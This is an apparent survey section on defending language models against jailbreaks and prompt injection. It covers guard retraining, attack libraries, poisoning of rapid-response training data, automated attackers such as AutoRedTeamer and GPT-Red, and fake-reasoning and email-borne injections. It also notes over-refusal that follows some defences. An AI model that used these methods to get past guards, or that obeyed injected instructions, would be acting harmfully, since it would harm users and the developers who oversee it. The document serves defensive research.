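When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, with no variants, about 12 per cent of attacks still worked, counting original and altered strategies together. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, about 1.3 per cent did. The strength of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Among models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attacks' success rate by only about 40 per cent, and a stronger model did not always do better.

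The likely reason is that a single example doesn't show a classifier which features of the attack matter. Suppose a pupil gets the tutoring assistant to write an essay on *Macbeth* by asking for it as a speech in a play. A classifier trained on a thousand copies of this message could learn to block any mention of *Macbeth*. If the training set instead contains a lab report, a book review and a history essay, all disguised as speeches, along with some innocent questions about plays, the classifier has to learn to recognise the disguise. A model doesn't need to be very capable to write such variants, because the pupil has already invented the trick, which is the hard part.

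Peng and colleagues suggest that a model's usefulness for writing jailbreaks also depends on how varied its output is and how hard it is to get past its safety training, since even a capable model is no use if it refuses.

Some repair methods gained little from the variants. The attack success rate roughly halved for the text-matching rules and for the classifier trained on embeddings. Adding protective text to the user's message did better than fine-tuning when there were no variants, but hardly improved as more were added.

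All five methods made the system refuse more harmless questions, though fine-tuning the guard caused only a small increase. The increase was small partly because the researchers adjusted the fine-tuned guard's blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before the repair. They also took the harmless training questions from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the test questions, and the original guard had probably never trained on that collection. A repaired guard might refuse more often when harmless questions are less like its training questions, such as those from a chemistry teacher.

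### What the benchmark makes easy

Real attackers would be harder to stop than the altered attacks in this test. The researchers chose the alterations themselves and did not adapt them to the repaired guard. An attacker can see what a new guard blocks and try something else, which is how Nasr and colleagues beat guard classifiers that had done well against fixed attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair method works may be able to design attacks around it.

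The test also gives the developer a successful jailbreak at the start. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but not in time to stop it, because a thorough review takes too long or costs too much to do during a conversation. Leaving that review until later is reasonable, but a real reviewer will miss some harmful answers. The test also measures progress by the number of examples seen, so it does not measure how long a developer would need to collect them.

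Some researchers have tried to prepare guards for changing attacks by training them against automated attackers. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guard trains continuously on attacks from a program that keeps developing new ones. The guard caught 95.0 per cent of unsafe inputs on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. But the benchmarks don't adapt to the guard, so this result doesn't measure how well it would catch attacks from someone who does.

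### Repairs in a commercial product

A developer needs to know how long a repair takes, and Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give figures from a product in daily use. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a small guard classifier that screens other companies' AI systems. Its staff used to update the guard by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat. An automated system now does most of this work in about 16 hours:

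- Staff confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples of it (2 hours).
- Language models write about 4,000 new conversations, half harmful and half harmless (5 hours).
- A program checks the labels, then picks out the conversations that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier ones (3 hours).
- The guard retrains on these conversations and on those kept from earlier repairs (6 hours).

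If the new guard falls a little short in testing, another round of training adds about eight hours.

The repairs greatly reduced both missed attacks and false refusals. Before its repair, the guard caught only 43 per cent of requests for help with gambling, a category it had not been trained on, and wrongly blocked 18 per cent of harmless test conversations. Afterwards it caught 99 per cent and wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent. With role-play disguises, the guard already caught 97 per cent of harmful requests before the repair, but it also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. The repair cut this to 1.7 per cent.

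The harmless half of the training data probably explains much of this. The system puts harmless requests into each new disguise, so the guard can't simply block everything that uses it. For a new subject, the system writes harmless requests on that subject, such as questions about how to avoid gambling. The easier conversations matter too. When Ming and colleagues trained the guard only on conversations it found difficult, it caught 90 per cent of the gambling requests and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of harmless ones.

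Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, which the system failed to handle twice because the models that write its training data were weak in that language. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it offers little protection against attacks that build up over a long conversation.

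Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and no outside group has reported the same results. The company judged success by its own tests, which used real traffic but not attackers who had studied the repaired guard. Reworded versions of a threat might therefore get past a guard that passed those tests. The 16-hour figure excludes the time before staff start work on a threat. If they need a week to notice it and gather 30 examples, cutting the repair from 65 hours to 16 shortens the total exposure from about ten days to eight.

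Staff still confirm every threat, partly to keep false or tampered reports out of the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tampered with 1 per cent of the training data in a rapid response system and got the retrained guard to block nearly every harmless question of a chosen kind, or to miss up to 96 per cent of harmful requests. Of the two countermeasures they tested, a screening model missed about 10 per cent of the tampered reports, and a writer trained to resist prompt injection stopped the one attack they tried on it. They didn't adapt their attacks to either countermeasure, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

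### Retraining as attacks drift

Rapid response deals with attacks that appear suddenly. Attacks also change gradually as people copy and modify each other's work, so a guard that isn't updated may slowly become less effective. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this by replaying jailbreaks from February to December 2023 in date order, mixed with harmless questions from the same months. The collection contains 3,900 jailbreaks, all universal, and 19,650 harmless questions.

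The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of this data, using labels that people had checked. They then kept one version of the detector fixed and retrained a second every week on all the data so far, with correct labels for every message. They also retrained a third version every week, but with labels from the detector itself. Each week's detector labelled the new messages as jailbreaks or not, and the researchers trained the next week's detector on those labels as if they were correct.

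The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector caught. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless questions that the detector flagged. The detectors in the last three rows used only one week of checked labels at the start.

| Checked labels at the start | Retraining | False alarm rate | Fixed detector | Retrained, correct labels | Retrained, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
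| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

With a month of checked labels, retraining without people worked as well as retraining with them. The gain from retraining is clearest at the strict false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which matters most for a service with many users. At that rate, among a million harmless messages and 1,000 jailbreaks, each detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 messages. The fixed detector would miss 42 jailbreaks and the retrained one would miss three. At the looser 1 per cent rate, the difference between the two detectors' scores is only as large as the uncertainty in the fixed detector's score, which is about two percentage points either way.

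A detector can learn from its own labels as long as attacks change slowly. Suppose pupils first disguise essays as speeches in plays, then as monologues, then as podcast scripts. A detector trained on the plays may recognise most of the monologues, train on them and then recognise the podcast scripts. If pupils switch straight from plays to a disguise unlike any in its training data, it will label the new messages as harmless and train on those wrong labels. The results with only one week of checked labels fit this explanation, since self-labelling helped less as the gaps between retraining grew and didn't help at all with two-month gaps.

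Trying to save money by retraining the detector on only the half of the data with its least certain predictions also weakened the method. The detector then caught 97.8 per cent of jailbreaks at the 1 per cent false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the fixed detector. Retraining monthly instead of weekly was a safer way to save money for a detector that had started with a full month of checked labels. Both schedules caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks in the last month of the data.

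The data probably make gradual change look easier to handle than it is. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse just 76 texts from a website where people voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten texts a day, favouring popular and rising ones, and attached a different harmful request to each. After a retrained detector has recognised one of these texts, the same text appears again with a new request. The researchers assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining helps against people who copy popular jailbreaks, but weak evidence about people who write their own.

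The retrained detector performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the data, and it found 10 per cent of the successful jailbreaks of one kind and 14 per cent of the other.

A second method, called active monitoring, found 51 and 79 per cent. It tests what an attack does instead of how it is worded. When the main model gives a harmful answer, the program separates the suspected trick from the request and tries the same trick with ten other harmful requests on a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak.

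Active monitoring is less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, and because it starts from a harmful answer, it can't stop an attack from succeeding the first time. But it caught 75 per cent of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed and that had produced harmful answers. A developer could use it to find new attacks for staff to examine, then add the confirmed ones to the guard's training data.

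### How long jailbreaks circulate

A one-day repair is most valuable if people would otherwise have used the attack for months. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known figures on how long attacks stay in use, although the figures describe the early days of ChatGPT. The team collected 1,405 jailbreak texts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and sorted them into 131 families with similar wording.

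About 91 per cent of the jailbreak families had fewer than nine texts, and on average two accounts shared each of these families over 42 days. For the larger families, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. Five texts worked in more than 95 per cent of tests against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. These durations measure how long people shared a jailbreak, which could be longer or shorter than the time it worked.

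Shen and colleagues also tested jailbreak texts from the 11 main families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate barely changed between the March 2023 version (68.5 per cent) and the June version (67.1 per cent), but fell to 10.3 per cent on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a jailbreak text that no longer worked, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the texts themselves.

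Simply rewording the attack texts undid part of this repair, bringing the average success rate back up to between 27 and 39 per cent, depending on the method, usually in fewer than ten attempts. The success rate of the best single text recovered from 48 to 86 per cent. A developer that tested its repair only on the original texts in 2023 would have thought it much stronger than it was. A guard trained on many variants of each attack should resist rewording better.

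The sharing records also show that a developer that watches only public websites can discover an attack late. One family began on Discord, where some users asked others not to share the texts on public platforms in case developers noticed. It reached the websites in the study after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The whole family circulated for 159 days, so a developer that saw it as soon as it reached those websites and repaired its guard the next day would have acted after more than two-thirds of that time.

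People may now abandon old jailbreaks sooner, since developers release models more often and update their guards between releases. They may also share valuable jailbreaks more privately. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how long a jailbreak lasts today, but they show that one can circulate for months when developers don't find it or don't fix it properly.

### What a repair depends on

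In all these experiments, a repair begins when a person or a program detects an attack. Faster repair therefore doesn't help against attacks that nobody finds, as in the attack-days example, and some harmful requests don't look like attacks. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that updates itself when it detects unusual inputs. Two of the new threats, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could lead to physical harm, were written in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in them and never updated. Sangfor often learned of such gaps from customers, and it also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data.

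A new jailbreak is easier to detect when many people use it for minor things. If hundreds of users try it to make a model swear before anyone uses it to plan a crime, the developer may be able to block it in time. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that jailbreak attempts by people who mean no harm can reveal the methods criminals would use. A developer can also look for attacks itself, as OpenAI does for its browser agent. Someone who works alone and saves a new jailbreak for one serious purpose gives the developer no such warning.

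Repairing a defence after an attack is also only enough if the harm done before the repair is tolerable. Peng and colleagues, like Barth and colleagues, doubt that reacting is enough where a single failure can cause great harm. Several attacks can also succeed before a repair. Sangfor's monitoring program, for example, flags a new subject only after 30 similar conversations, by which time up to 30 people may have received the help they wanted. That is tolerable if they wanted gambling tips, but not if they wanted instructions for spreading a disease.

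Finally, the developer needs a part of the system it can change quickly, because Piet and colleagues note that the main model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate guard meets this need only if every request has to pass through it, which a developer that runs its own model can ensure.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a guard with the weights and keep improving the guard, and a company that offers the downloaded model to its own customers may well install each update. This could work reasonably well against prompt injections, because the person running the agent is usually the one the attack would hurt. With jailbreaks, the person running the model may be the attacker, who has a strong reason to leave the guard out. The developer also can't see conversations on other people's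 computers, so it may never learn that anyone has misused the model.

Publishing a safer version of a model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer can't recall them. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working for as long as someone keeps that copy.

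## Whether a library of known attacks protects against new ones

After each repair, the developer has a record of an attack and its variants. Developers and researchers can add such records to an *attack library*, a maintained collection of known attacks used to test or train defences. A library helps more against future attacks that closely resemble the old ones.

New attacks may mostly recombine old parts. If some pupils have disguised essays as plays and others have asked for essays in French, the next pupil may ask the tutoring assistant for a play in French. In that case a growing library should eventually contain most of the parts an attacker could use, and training on it should help against attacks nobody has tried yet. But some attacks may be new in kind, such as a string of meaningless characters that a program found by trial and error, and an assistant trained on plays and French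 essays has learned nothing about such strings.

### When defence against one attack carries over to others

A library of known attacks may not protect against new ones even if attackers only reuse known techniques, because a few techniques can be combined in many ways. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a forbidden aim hidden by one or more "skills", such as role-play or metaphor. With 20 skills, an attacker can make 190 pairs or 1,140 sets of three.

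In their game, a defender divides a limited budget among these combinations and the attacker uses the one with the weakest defence. For a single forbidden aim, the chance of catching combination *s* is

$$a_s=\min\Bigl\{1,\;\sum_{t}T_{t\to s}\,r_t\Bigr\}$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the effort the defender spends on combination *t*, and *T<sub>t→s</sub>* is the share of that effort that also helps against *s*. The table gives illustrative values for the attacker's chance of success when the defender has enough budget to block ten combinations completely and spreads it evenly.

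| Skills combined | Possible combinations | Nothing carries over | 1% carries over to every other combination | 10% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 190 | 95% | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99% | 89% | 0% |

If none of the effort spent defending against one attack carries over to others, the defender has almost no chance against attacks that combine three skills. If a tenth of it carries over, the defender can block them all. Real defences won't carry over this evenly. Training against one kind of role-play may help a lot against another kind and not at all against meaningless strings. Wu and colleagues also point out that combining more skills can make the answer less useful to the attacker. For example, an essay written as a riddle in an obscure dialect may be of no use to a student who has to hand it in.

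### Tests on attacks left out of training

Researchers can measure how well a defence protects against new kinds of attack by training it on some kinds and testing it on others. Khan and P (2026) did this in *Antares-Smaug* with Laya, an open model that picks one option from a list, such as whether a customer's message is positive, negative or neutral. The attacker adds to the message or alters its characters to make Laya choose wrongly.

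The table compares two versions of Laya. The second had the same training as the first, plus 761 examples that each contained one of five fixed instructions to choose a particular option. The rates are shares of the items that each version got right before the attack.

| Attack | Without the extra examples | With the extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions like those in the extra examples | 24.1% | 0.7% |
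| Instructions in new wording | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| Text that imitates the model's own replies | 36.6% | 3.9% |
| Claims that a reviewer has confirmed the answer | 37.5% | 3.9% |
| Long passages that keep naming the wanted option | 21.1% | 10.1% |
| Invisible, look-alike or otherwise altered characters | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| Long irrelevant passages | 22.0% | 20.0% |

Five instructions were enough to protect Laya against false claims about reviewers, which contain no instructions, probably because both kinds of attack name the option the attacker wants. In the original public version of Laya, a harmless sentence that named an option made the model choose it in 40 per cent of cases, and a sentence that rejected an option by name did so in 32 per cent. A command that named no option worked in only 5 per cent. Altered characters don't depend on naming an option, so the extra examples didn't help against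 them.

Khan and P also made a stricter comparison, using a control model trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Training on known attacks cut the success rate of unseen sentence attacks from 33 to 3 per cent, but the rate for character edits fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, even though the training attacks included some character edits. Against the trained model, an average unseen string succeeded on 5 per cent of items, but an attacker who tried 34 strings on each item and kept the best succeeded on 58 per cent.

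These results come from one small model and synthetic data. The same researchers wrote both the known attacks and the "unseen" ones, so real attackers may come up with attacks that are less like the known ones.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a narrower test, of a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system instructions. The researchers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98 per cent of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract the same thing, which probably makes a new one easier to recognise.

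Training on a wider variety of jailbreaks seems to help a model resist new ones. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. Adding three more sources of jailbreaks to the training data made the model more resistant to two attack methods it had not seen. However, one of these methods, TAP, closely resembles PAIR, which was among the three additions. In both, a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The improvement may also be partly due to the larger number of training examples.

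Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their 2023 jailbreak record and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Early attacks were therefore a good guide to most later ones, though partly because the same popular texts kept reappearing. Jailbreaks written by people also tend to share a basic idea. *CHASE* (2026) cites a finding that 98 per cent of jailbreaks collected from real use involved some kind of pretence, most often playing a character.

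The recombination hypothesis therefore holds fairly well for jailbreaks that people write and share, but poorly for automated attacks of an unfamiliar kind. Most of those attacks got past even the detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week.

### How a defence can overfit to a library

Nasr and colleagues blamed overfitting for the weakness of trained defences, and classifiers can overfit too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 examples from 18 public collections. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from, perhaps by its formatting. Another classifier, trained to identify a prompt's collection, was right 96.6 per cent of the time.

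To measure the effect, Fomin left one collection at a time out of the training data and tested on it. He measured AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For one model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when the test collection was new. The classifier therefore put 8.8 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4 per cent. Across four models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points, and standard remedies, including adversarial training, didn't close the gap. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but he has published his testing code so others can check the result.

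Finished products have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on public prompts to 33.8 per cent on new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, though it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

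Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts, but his test can't confirm this because the new prompts may also have been harder. Many of them presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Either way, a customer who chose a guard by its public score would have greatly overestimated how well it handled new prompts.

Developers can reduce the risk of overfitting by keeping whole families of attack in the library out of training. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts is not enough, because they would contain the same tricks as the other nine-tenths.

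Developers can also train a model on attacks that a program finds by searching. In *CHASE*, an attacking model has to find its own rewordings without templates. *CHASE* reports that training on these attacks protected a model more broadly than training on fixed templates. But the trained model also refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, games and role-play, because attackers often use these as disguises. A tutoring assistant trained this way might refuse to help with a school play.

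Some defences gain little from a library of known attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how it combines information from different words. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44 per cent of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and computer-generated strings to the training data raised this to only 96.58 per cent. For this defence, learning to recognise harmful aims seems to have mattered much more than learning how attacks hide them.

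### A library that grows by itself

People can't add every new attack by hand for long, so some researchers have automated the work. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, built a system in which language models maintain the library and use it to test other models. It adds an attack in four steps:

1. The program searches an academic database for papers on jailbreaks from the past year. It scores each paper on how new the method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly works.
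2. It proposes attacks from the best papers, including new ones that combine ideas from several papers.
3. A language model writes code for each proposal.
4. The program tries the code on part of HarmBench. If the attack succeeds less than 30 per cent of the time, the model revises it. Attacks that pass go into the library with their results.

Zhou and colleagues started the library with four attacks that people had designed, and the system added eight more. During a test, another language model chooses which attacks to apply to each harmful request, often several in a row. It consults a memory of similar requests, the success rate and cost of each attack, and the combinations that have worked.

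Against GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69 per cent of HarmBench requests, using 16 queries for each. Without the memory, it succeeded on 43 per cent and needed 24 queries. When it chose attacks at random, it succeeded on only 12 per cent. A single expert-written jailbreak used on every request succeeded on 37 per cent, so a library can be less effective than one good attack if nobody knows which entry to use.

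The new attacks added less. On Llama 3.1 70B, they raised the success rate from 75 per cent with only the four original attacks to 82 per cent with both sets, a gain of seven percentage points, or about 17 of the 240 requests. The attacks the system had added reached 78 per cent on their own, slightly better than the original ones, so they could replace the originals if those stopped working.

Combining old attacks was more productive. The best combination the system found joined the expert-written jailbreak to a method that hides words in pictures made of text characters. It succeeded on 83 per cent of requests, compared with 63 per cent for the jailbreak alone. Combinations also did better against defences. RPO, the protective instruction that Nasr and colleagues later defeated, cut PAIR's success rate from 60 to 7 per cent but AutoRedTeamer's only from 82 to 39 per cent. A developer that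 tests each entry in its library separately may therefore badly overestimate its defences.

AutoRedTeamer only attacks models. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a defence on its library, so their results don't show how well such a library would protect a model. They also warn that the system may find weaknesses specific to one model, and so give false confidence. The system learns mainly from published papers, so it can't pick up a jailbreak that a criminal keeps secret, and it learns of other attacks only after somebody has written them up.

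### What public collections contain and how they age

The public collection JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. HarmBench, also public, provides harmful requests and a standard way to compare attacks and defences. Testers can take harmful requests from either collection and disguise them in various ways. Open-source tools such as garak and PyRIT automatically send known attacks to a model.

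Other collections hold the disguises themselves, and their quality varies. JailbreakHub contains texts from Reddit, Discord and other websites. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 distinct texts from it and found only 938 universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were stories written for a single purpose, and some were notes for users. Training a guard on the uncorrected labels could make it block harmless role-play.

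Many attacks in these collections are also old. JailbreakChat, the website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked, is no longer maintained. Young's 2025 test had 935 prompts that a guard should refuse, and 500 of them came from a collection of 2022 and 2023 jailbreaks.

A library entry can lose its value when developers change their models. The expert-written jailbreak in AutoRedTeamer's library succeeded on 91 per cent of requests to Mixtral 8x7B, but only 14 per cent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) also found that an attack's success depends strongly on the model, and recommends testing with a small but varied set of attacks instead of one typical method. An attack that fails on a current model may still be worth keeping because it could work on a later one.

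Automation can keep a collection more up to date. Jailbreak Foundry's system turns a paper about an attack into working code in 28.2 minutes on average. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, uses existing attack programs to generate a large pool of prompts, then selects the most effective ones as a test. The prompts also worked well on 13 models that weren't used to select them. Running the process again produces a fresh test with little human work, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test prompts in advance. But the new prompts still come from existing attack programs, so they don't prepare developers for a new kind of attack.

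### When a public library helps attackers

An attacker can use a public library too. JailbreakChat showed the most popular jailbreaks first, so a beginner could find a working one without any skill. Researchers usually compromise by describing an attack without releasing their code, but tools such as Jailbreak Foundry make this less effective. If a program can write the code from the paper in half an hour, withholding the code will barely delay a capable attacker.

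Publication is also hard to reverse. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 dated copies of JailbreakChat from the Internet Archive, and anyone looking for old jailbreaks could have done the same.

Publication does help defenders. Without public records, Piet and colleagues could not have measured how attacks change, and outsiders would have to trust each developer's account of its own safety. Some jailbreaks also already circulate widely, so adding them to a library helps attackers little. As with the software flaws Rescorla studied, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether developers can fix the weakness before the attack is published. This is much easier for hosted models than for models whose weights have been downloaded.

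Zhou and colleagues reported the weaknesses they found to the models' developers before publishing. A library's owners can also publish the general kinds of attack and their success rates, but give the full texts only to developers and testers they trust. Companies do something similar when they exchange attack reports privately. This seems the best approach for attacks that could enable serious harm, though it makes results harder for outsiders to check, and a private library would be a valuable target for thieves.

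### Testing, training and setting a minimum standard

The strongest case for a library is *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that earlier repairs still work. This is useful even if old attacks don't predict new ones. Dai and colleagues found that training image classifiers against the newest attack can weaken protection against earlier ones, and a regression test would reveal such a loss. The test should include rewordings and combinations of the stored attacks, as well as harmless requests in the same disguises. Jailbreak Foundry suggests releasing a library in numbered versions so that developers can compare results over time as it grows.

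Training on a library of known attacks can protect a model well against new attacks that share an essential part with old ones, as in Khan and P's experiment, and more variety in the library probably helps. It shouldn't replace the search for new attacks, because the training in that experiment did almost nothing against attacks that altered characters. Developers also need to check for extra false refusals, which came with *CHASE*'s broader protection.

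A library is least reliable as a minimum standard that a system must meet before release. If public attacks work on a system, people with little skill can probably misuse it, which is why independent testers such as FAR.AI use public techniques. A pass is much less informative than a failure, because adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that did well on fixed tests. Qwen3Guard would have met a buyer's requirement of 90 per cent accuracy on Young's public prompts, but it misjudged about two-thirds of his new ones.

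## What developers report from continuous red-teaming

An attack library contains only attacks that have already been found. To find new ones before outsiders do, OpenAI trains language models to attack its own products, then trains the products to resist those attacks. The company's reports from December 2025 to September 2026 describe large gains in resistance to prompt injection. It is harder to tell how much the repeated attacks contributed, because much else changed between models.

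### Attacking a browser agent first

The agent in the Atlas browser can click and type much as its user would, so an instruction hidden in an email could make it forward a tax document or send money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks and repairs the agent:

1. A language model that plays the attacker writes a hidden instruction with a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email.
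2. A simulator runs the agent on a task in which it comes across the instruction, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the instruction and tests it again, several times, before submitting a final version.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that work, so it gets better at finding them.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist, and sends the new version to users.
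5. Engineers use the same records to improve other defences, such as monitoring and the safety instructions that the agent receives.

A harmful task in a browser can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether the attack worked. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with feedback that comes this late.

The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. If OpenAI fixed the agent before anyone else used these strategies, users were never exposed to them. But OpenAI can't be sure that no one else used them first, since a criminal who had found one would have kept quiet about it.

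OpenAI released the repaired agent to all Atlas users as a security update, so this was continuous red-teaming in the full sense. However, it did not report the attack success rates before and after the update or the number of days between discovery and repair, so outsiders cannot calculate how much exposure the update prevented.

OpenAI doesn't expect this work to end. It thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also copies attacks it sees in real use and feeds them into the same process. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it specific tasks. The advice to give specific tasks fits Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks work more often when a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions it finds.

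### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacker that it had trained on a much wider range of tasks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain the method. (Their paper is separate from the 2021 experiment in which Wallace, Williams and colleagues paid crowdworkers to fool a reading test.)

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, like the small models that Liu and colleagues trained, but against many defenders instead of one. Each round of training for prompt injections works roughly as follows:

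1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a document, and a model to defend against the attack.
2. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as stealing a password, and one place to put the attack, such as a search result.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits its best version.
4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
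5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.
6. The program updates both models and starts again.

The defender earns its full reward only if it finishes the task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The rules let GPT-Red change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, which stops it from winning in ways that no real attacker could. They also limit what the defender learns to resist. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the guarantee covers only the changes the attacker is allowed to make, but a real attacker might be able to plant text in two emails or on several websites at once.

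In early runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow type of attack. Adding more defenders with different strengths made GPT-Red search for the weaknesses of each. In one early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always work on the others. Using varied defenders may avoid the problem in the Go experiment, where nine rounds of attackers all used variations of the same ring. Later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, so they had not simply specialised in the latest opponent.

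Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and one that learned during self-play. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to attacks outside its training. This supports the idea that an attacker should change along with its target. But the tasks were simple, such as getting a model to break a rule about its output. Even the fixed attackers wrote new attacks, so the experiment didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to train on a list of old attacks.

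Other developers had already trained models to resist attacks in this general way. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of rewarding a model for resisting attacks. They say the attacks used in such training usually come from people, prompted language models or real use, and, like Nasr and colleagues, they think these collections of attacks are too small. They include Google's 2025 work on defending Gemini among earlier projects that only prompted their attacker models or trained them on narrow goals in a few settings. OpenAI's method differs mainly in its scale and in the number of situations GPT-Red practises on.

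### Results against prompt injection

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. Indirect injections, the familiar kind, are hidden in text that an agent reads. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example by getting a model to reveal a PIN it should keep secret. A direct injection is closer to a jailbreak, although the forbidden result may be harmless.

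The table gives the share of attacks or attempts that succeeded, with results from the GPT-Red paper, the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's announcement of the attacker (*GPT‑Red*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Fake reasoning" attacks imitate the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem, so the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier conclusion.

| Model | Known attacks through connected apps (indirect) | Known attacks through search and other tools (indirect) | Fake reasoning (direct) | Attempts by GPT-Red (indirect) | Attempts by GPT-Red (direct) |
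|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% | 94.8% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 9.0% | 4.1% | 3.77% | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test retired | Test retired | Not given | 0.21% | 0.01% |

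An early version of GPT-Red discovered the fake reasoning attack. OpenAI trained later models on attacks of this kind, and the attacks' success rate fell from about 95 per cent to under 10 per cent.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, an outside team found nearly the same attack at about the same time, while competing in a public contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to look for flaws in one of its open-weight models. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack before the team first described its version. Rescorla doubted the value of looking for flaws that nobody else would find, but outsiders did find this one. Although this is only one case, it suggests that at least some of GPT-Red's discoveries are attacks that real people would otherwise use first.

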